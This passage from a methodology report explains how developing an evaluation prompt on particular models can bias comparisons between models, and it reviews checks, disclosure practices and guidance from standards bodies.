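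### Leaving one family out

Two benchmark papers test for a similar bias in how items were chosen. M-GATE's grammar sentences had to mislead at least two of the five panel models, so the selection worked against those models and perhaps against others in the same families. To test for this, Burkert and colleagues excluded each family's panel model in turn and kept only the sentences that had misled at least two of the other four. This left between 2,196 and 2,405 of the 3,000 sentences.

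They then rescored every model on the remaining sentences. These were easier for all models, so they compared the family's average change in score with the average change of all other models. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the best model on the full test scored 0.36.

| Family | Gain relative to other models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0.113 | 0.094 to 0.133 |
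| DeepSeek | 0.069 | 0.058 to 0.079 |
| xAI | 0.068 | 0.060 to 0.077 |
| Google | 0.022 | 0.013 to 0.032 |
| OpenAI | −0.014 | −0.021 to −0.006 |

The xAI model on the panel, Grok 4.1 Fast, isn't in the ranking, so the whole effect for xAI fell on two other models in the same family, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. An evaluator who develops a prompt on a small model and then compares larger models in its family with those from other families may have the same problem.

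Burkert and colleagues conclude that the bias is immaterial for Google and OpenAI, whose models lead the grammar ranking. They are probably right, but the check is weakest for these two families because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 helped break ties in the final choice of sentences, and rescoring can't undo their influence on that choice.

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require outside tools. Models from several families had written the tasks, so the team recomputed each model's score without the tasks written by its own family. The ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.997), but GLM-5.1's score fell from 50.3% to 46.4%, which moved it from second place to third.

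On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family than on the rest, but the difference varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini scored 28.2 points higher and GLM-5.1 25.5 higher, while MiniMax-M3 scored 19.0 lower and Claude Haiku 4.5 18.5 lower. Some of this may reflect difficulty, because a model will score well on its own family's tasks if they are easy, even without an unfair advantage. Comparing a model's change with the other models' change, as Burkert and colleagues do, largely corrects for this, but removing tasks separately for each model doesn't.

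The high rank correlation also offers limited reassurance. The models' scores ranged from 7% to 51%, so most pairs were too far apart to swap ranks, and seven of the models had no own-family tasks to remove.

Item selection is only an analogy for prompt iteration. An evaluator can delete an item from stored results without affecting the replies to other items, but deleting a sentence from a prompt may change every reply, so it requires new runs. The bias can also have the opposite sign, because M-GATE kept sentences that the panel models got wrong, while an evaluator who revises a prompt usually keeps wording that helps the development model. Evaluators therefore can't use the sizes of the shifts in these benchmarks to estimate the bias from a prompt.

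If the log records which model prompted each edit, the evaluator can remove the edits prompted by only one model family, run every model with the reduced prompt, and check whether that family's score drops more than the others'. For Potash's game, the evaluator would allow contrasts again and rerun all six models. This method is imperfect because later edits may depend on the ones removed. Developing the prompt again without that family avoids this problem but takes much more work.

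### A minimum check for a small team

A team that lacks the resources for a crossover test can run all its models on a subsample of items with four prompts: the first draft, the final prompt and two paraphrases of the final prompt. The first draft serves as a baseline, so the team has to save it before making any revisions. The UK AI Security Institute's checklist for getting the best performance out of a model also includes a baseline.

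The team should draw the subsample at random from the held-out items, taking whole passages if the benchmark groups its questions by passage. With six models and a subsample of 200 items, the three extra prompts require 3,600 replies, compared with 6,000 for a main run of 1,000 items.

The paraphrases should change the wording without changing the task. Messing requires prompt variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. A person should write the paraphrases before seeing the results. Marcuzzi and colleagues decided against using language models to paraphrase their benchmark texts because this could add biases specific to those models, and paraphrasing a template with a model carries the same risk.

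Suppose A was the development model and two of the six models score as follows:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 61 | 63 | −2 |
| Final prompt | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| First paraphrase | 73 | 69 | 4 |
| Second paraphrase | 71 | 68 | 3 |

The revisions moved the gap by 8 points towards A. Both paraphrases keep more than half of that shift, so most of it probably comes from what the edits tell the models to do rather than their exact wording. An evaluator who tested only paraphrases would have missed this, because the paraphrases contain the same edits. For the same reason, averaging over many paraphrases, as Mizrahi and colleagues proposed, wouldn't remove the bias.

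To put an interval on the shift, the team calculates how much A's result on each item changed from the first draft to the final prompt, and subtracts the change in B's result. The calculation has to keep all the results for an item together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) follows the same rule for paraphrased questions, because answers to different versions of one question aren't independent.

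If a new prompt changes about one result in six for each model, the 95% interval for the 8-point shift runs from about 0 to 16 points with 200 items, and from about −3 to 19 points with 100. Even with 200 items, this check will reliably detect only shifts of about 11 points or more, so it can reveal a template that strongly favors one model but can't rule out a bias of 2 or 3 points.

A shift in the gap may come from fixing a faulty first draft rather than from bias. The team should read the items that A got wrong with the first draft and right with the final prompt. If most of them were right answers that the parser couldn't read until the prompt stated a format, the revisions probably corrected a fault that had hurt A more than B. If most of the gains came from a rule against one of A's habits, the 6-point lead is suspect, and a crossover test would be most worth paying for with this pair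 of models.

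## What should a report say about how its prompt was written?

The evaluator has to explain how the prompt developed, because the final version doesn't show which models' mistakes the edits were meant to correct. Readers can sometimes guess, for instance when a ban on one particular phrase suggests that some model kept using it, but most edits don't contain such clues.

### What to disclose

| The report should give | So that a reader can judge |
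|---|---|
| The full final prompt, including any system message and examples | What the models had to do, and whether another wording changes the result |
| The number and content of the revisions, and the first draft | Whether the edits corrected real faults or one model's habits |
| The development models, and roughly how many replies the evaluator read from each | Which models the prompt may suit |
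| The items used in the pilot | How far luck may have inflated the scores |
| When the evaluator froze the prompt | Whether reported results could have influenced it |
| What happened to data from earlier versions | Whether all the results come from the same prompt |
| Exceptions for particular models, in wording or settings | Where the models' treatment differed |
| The likely direction of any bias | Which conclusions it threatens |

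The most important entry is the list of development models, which takes only a few words. It includes any model whose replies the evaluator read, even if only to check that the program ran. The number of replies read from each model also matters, because someone who read 300 from one model and 10 from another probably fitted the prompt mostly to the first.

A report should mention discarded wordings as well as the number of revisions, which can mislead on its own. An evaluator who tried eight wordings and kept two made more choices than one who tried two and kept both. If the report includes the first draft, outsiders can run it alongside the final prompt and see how much the gap between the models' scores changes. They would learn more from a crossover test, but it takes more work.

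A report that says which way the bias runs should explain why, as Potash did for Claude Opus 5, so that readers can check the assumptions.

A public record makes a freezing date more convincing. NAAIMES considers preregistration best practice, and defines it as settling and approving the experiments, and even drafting the report, before starting to set up the model to be tested. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting AI evaluations. A preregistered prompt can't have been influenced by the reported results. But the evaluator may still have piloted it on one of the compared models, unless they followed NAAIMES's order strictly and kept all of those models out of the pilot.

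Some prompts are too dangerous to publish, such as those that get a model to ignore its safeguards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government department ISED, advises evaluators to share such material only with trusted parties. Evaluators can still publish most of such a prompt's history, because the development models, the number of revisions and the date it was frozen are of no use to an attacker.

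### Why "the same prompt for all models" is not enough

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* says that using one standard template "is what makes the models comparable", but a reader can't tell from this where the template came from.

Suppose three evaluators each write "we used the same prompt for all models". The first wrote the prompt without looking at any replies, the second chose the one of ten wordings that scored highest for model A, and the third chose the one of ten with the highest average score across A and B. The sentence is true in all three cases, and the printed prompts might be identical. But if A and B are equally sensitive to wording, only the second evaluator's choice shifts the score gap in A's favor on average.

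Researchers often publish a prompt without describing how they developed it. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026) examined 286 papers published since 2022 at three leading software-engineering conferences.

| What the paper reports | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The prompts, word for word | 70% |
| Reasons for how the prompts were constructed | 59% |
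| Any refining or tuning of the prompts | 47% |
| Results for different versions of a prompt | 44% |
| Prompting as a threat to the validity of the results | 23% |
| The exact version of the model | 16% |

The other 53% of papers give no sign that anyone refined the prompts. Some of those researchers may have used their first draft and others probably revised it without saying so, but readers can't tell the two groups apart.

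Korn and colleagues also wrote a prompt that asked language models to pick out relevant papers. They print its full text and name the three models they used. They explain that they tested various prompts on multiple models and kept the one that found the largest number of relevant papers. With that prompt, GPT-4.1-mini found 95% of the relevant papers in a hand-checked set, DeepSeek-V3 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 78%.

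Their description doesn't say how many prompts they tried or give each model's results with the rejected prompts, so part of GPT-4.1-mini's lead could come from the choice of prompt. This hardly matters for their study, because they kept every paper that at least one model selected and then checked those papers by hand, but it would matter much more to someone who cited the figures to compare the models.

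### A shared prompt with exceptions

Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested five models as assistants for tasks such as finding a restaurant. At each turn, the model had to update a belief state, a structured record of what the user wants. A program used the record to search a database.

In their method section, Hudeček and Dušek write that they chose "universal prompts used for all LLMs in this work" based on a few preliminary tests. In their limitations section, they say they spent some time looking for a prompt that would work with all the models and then made "model-specific modifications". The required belief state format varied between models, and some models received their own instructions.

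These exceptions could affect the ranking. Without worked examples, ChatGPT got the whole belief state right on 13% of turns in one dataset, compared with 2% to 6% for the other four models. Hudeček and Dušek saw outputs with an invalid structure from all five models, and they list this among the errors that better prompting could probably fix. If the format they chose for ChatGPT suited it better than the other formats suited their models, part of ChatGPT's lead came from the prompt.

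The task also changed after preliminary tests. Models had trouble listing everything the user wanted at every turn, so the final prompts asked only for what had changed. That may have helped some models more than others, and the paper doesn't report results for both versions.

Measured against the list, the study does fairly well on development models, since the search for a workable prompt evidently involved all five. It also discloses exceptions, and the method section refers readers to the limitations. But it doesn't report how many revisions were made, which dialogues the pilot used or which models the changes probably favoured. Someone who read only the method section would think that all five models had the same prompt.

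### Recent statements

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models act on the values they profess, has a more informative statement. The researchers tried several wordings of the first task on GPT-4o-mini, found that its answers were 92% consistent and settled on one wording. For the other two tasks, they compared prompts written by experts with prompts that an optimiser had tuned on GPT-4o-mini. They kept the experts' prompts, which scored higher on one task and the same on the other. They used the same prompts for GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Flash.

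The researchers say which model they used to choose the prompts, what they compared and why they made their choice. That model, GPT-4o-mini, isn't one of the four in the main comparison, but it comes from the same company as GPT-4o, so any bias probably favours GPT-4o. The researchers don't discuss this possible bias in their account of the setup or identify the dialogues they used.

The 92% figure is also weaker support for using a single wording than it appears. It shows that GPT-4o-mini's answers changed little with the wording, but Llama's or Qwen's might have changed much more. However, the researchers chose prompts that made GPT-4o-mini's behaviour match its stated values more closely, so that choice can't easily explain the paper's main finding that models often fail to act on their stated values.

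*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* needs only a few sentences to disclose how its prompts were written, because nobody tuned them. The researchers say that they wrote the prompts for Jev and that the two open-weight comparison models would probably score higher if allowed to reason before answering. A reader can see that both choices probably favour Jev. The researchers also acknowledge that other wordings could change the results in either direction, but they name two datasets on which their wording may have lowered Jev's score and none on which it may have raised it.

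*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used one standard prompt and did not vary it systematically, but reports that the researchers "observed no changes in model responses when modifying the phrasing". This is much less useful, because the paper doesn't give the number of wordings, questions or models they tested. If none of 50 answers had changed, the true rate of change could still be about 6%, enough to reverse a close ranking. The result is also surprising, given how often changing the template made a right answer wrong in the study by Hua and colleagues.

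Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty by choosing prompts according to a rule, which leaves little room to fit the wording to a favourite model. *Medmarks*, a collection of medical benchmarks, used each benchmark's original prompt if there was one. Otherwise it took a prompt from HELM or another widely used testing program, and it wrote its own, based on existing ones, only if neither source had a suitable prompt. *Medmarks* did change a few prompts to save time and money, and gives the details in an appendix. But a borrowed prompt may already have been adjusted to suit certain models. HELM Lite, for example, added instructions to fix problems with chat models, and anyone who reuses its wording also reuses those instructions.

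### What current standards require

Official guidance mostly covers the final prompt. ISED advises evaluators to report the model's version and settings, including "system or user prompts", in enough detail for others to repeat the test or relate it to their own use. It doesn't ask how the prompts were developed, but it does ask evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. These can be a useful clue, because a company that compares its own model with its rivals' has probably read far more of its own model's replies.

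In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released the first public draft of its voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, and invited comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton University researchers, says the draft asks evaluators to document their settings, share details of the evaluation and qualify their claims. These practices clearly cover the final prompt, but may not cover earlier versions or the models used to test them.

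The Princeton researchers also quote a warning in the draft that differences in prompt format "may introduce random or systematic variations". The variation is random if the prompt was untuned and systematic if it was tuned on a single model, so a reader needs the prompt's history to know which to expect. The draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Transcripts of the reported runs would show the final prompt in use, but only the pilot's transcripts would show which replies led to each revision.

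The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a broader standard. According to NAAIMES, one of its appendices requires model evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". Reproducing a result requires only the final prompt. Internal validity means the result has the cause the evaluator thinks it has, so a gap between models created by prompt tuning would lack it. But an evaluator could accept the need for internal validity without realising that it requires a list of prompt revisions.

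*Inference for Reasoning Models*, a technical guide from November 2026, has a more detailed list of what should accompany a benchmark result. The list includes the prompt, the scoring method, the limit on reply length, the exact model and the uncertainty, but not how the prompt was written.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators who revise a prompt document "what was changed, why it was changed, and how the change affected results". They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final ones. The purpose is to let others judge whether the final procedure is a fair test of "the model's capabilities". That phrase refers to a single model, and the guidance doesn't cover reporting which of several compared models the evaluator looked at while revising the prompt. Evaluators who follow the guidance will already have this information in their logs and only need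 to publish it.

In software engineering, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the full list. It asks researchers to "report prompt evolution and any LLM-suggested refinements", describe how they selected their prompts and specify whether they reused them across models. If they take a prompt from an existing benchmark, they should disclose and justify any changes. A researcher who reports all of this will probably name the development model, though the guidelines don't directly ask for it.

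Reviewers may push for more disclosure. Korn and colleagues surveyed 105 members of the committees that select papers for the three conferences. The reviewers' expectations differed from what papers report, especially on model versions, the reasons for choosing a prompt and threats to validity.

### A model statement

An adequate disclosure can be short. This one describes an invented comparison of five models:

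> We developed the prompt on 40 pilot items and report results on 800 others. We revised it three times after reading about 120 replies from Model A and 20 from Model B. Two revisions clarified the answer format. The third banned closing remarks, which only A had made, so it may favour A. We froze version 4 on March 3, before any reported run, and excluded all pilot data from the results. All five models received this version. We later raised Model D's token limit, which had cut off 31 replies, and reran all its items. Appendix B contains all four versions and the replies that led to each change.

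The statement doesn't prove that the comparison is fair, but it gives critics details they can check. The evaluators read no pilot replies from models C, D and E, so "only A" means that, in 20 replies, A made closing remarks and B didn't. Anyone who doubts the third revision can remove it and run the models again. The evaluators raised Model D's limit after its first results, so a careful reader will also ask whether any other model's replies were cut off.

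### When the history is unknown

Many published comparisons have no such statement. Someone who cites one should limit the result to the prompt used: "Model A scored six points higher than Model B with the prompt used in the study." Writing that A is better at the task would go beyond the evidence. "With identical wording" is also more accurate than "under identical conditions", because the models may have had different settings or hidden instructions.

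If a paper doesn't mention any prompt revisions, the accurate description is "the paper reports no prompt revisions", not "the authors did not tune the prompt". Calling the comparison biased would be equally wrong, since the evaluator may have used the first draft or paid equal attention to every model's results while revising. A table that combines results from several papers could include a column for the model used to develop the prompt, with "not reported" where necessary, so readers can see which comparisons lack this information. The writer can also ask the authors which model they used.
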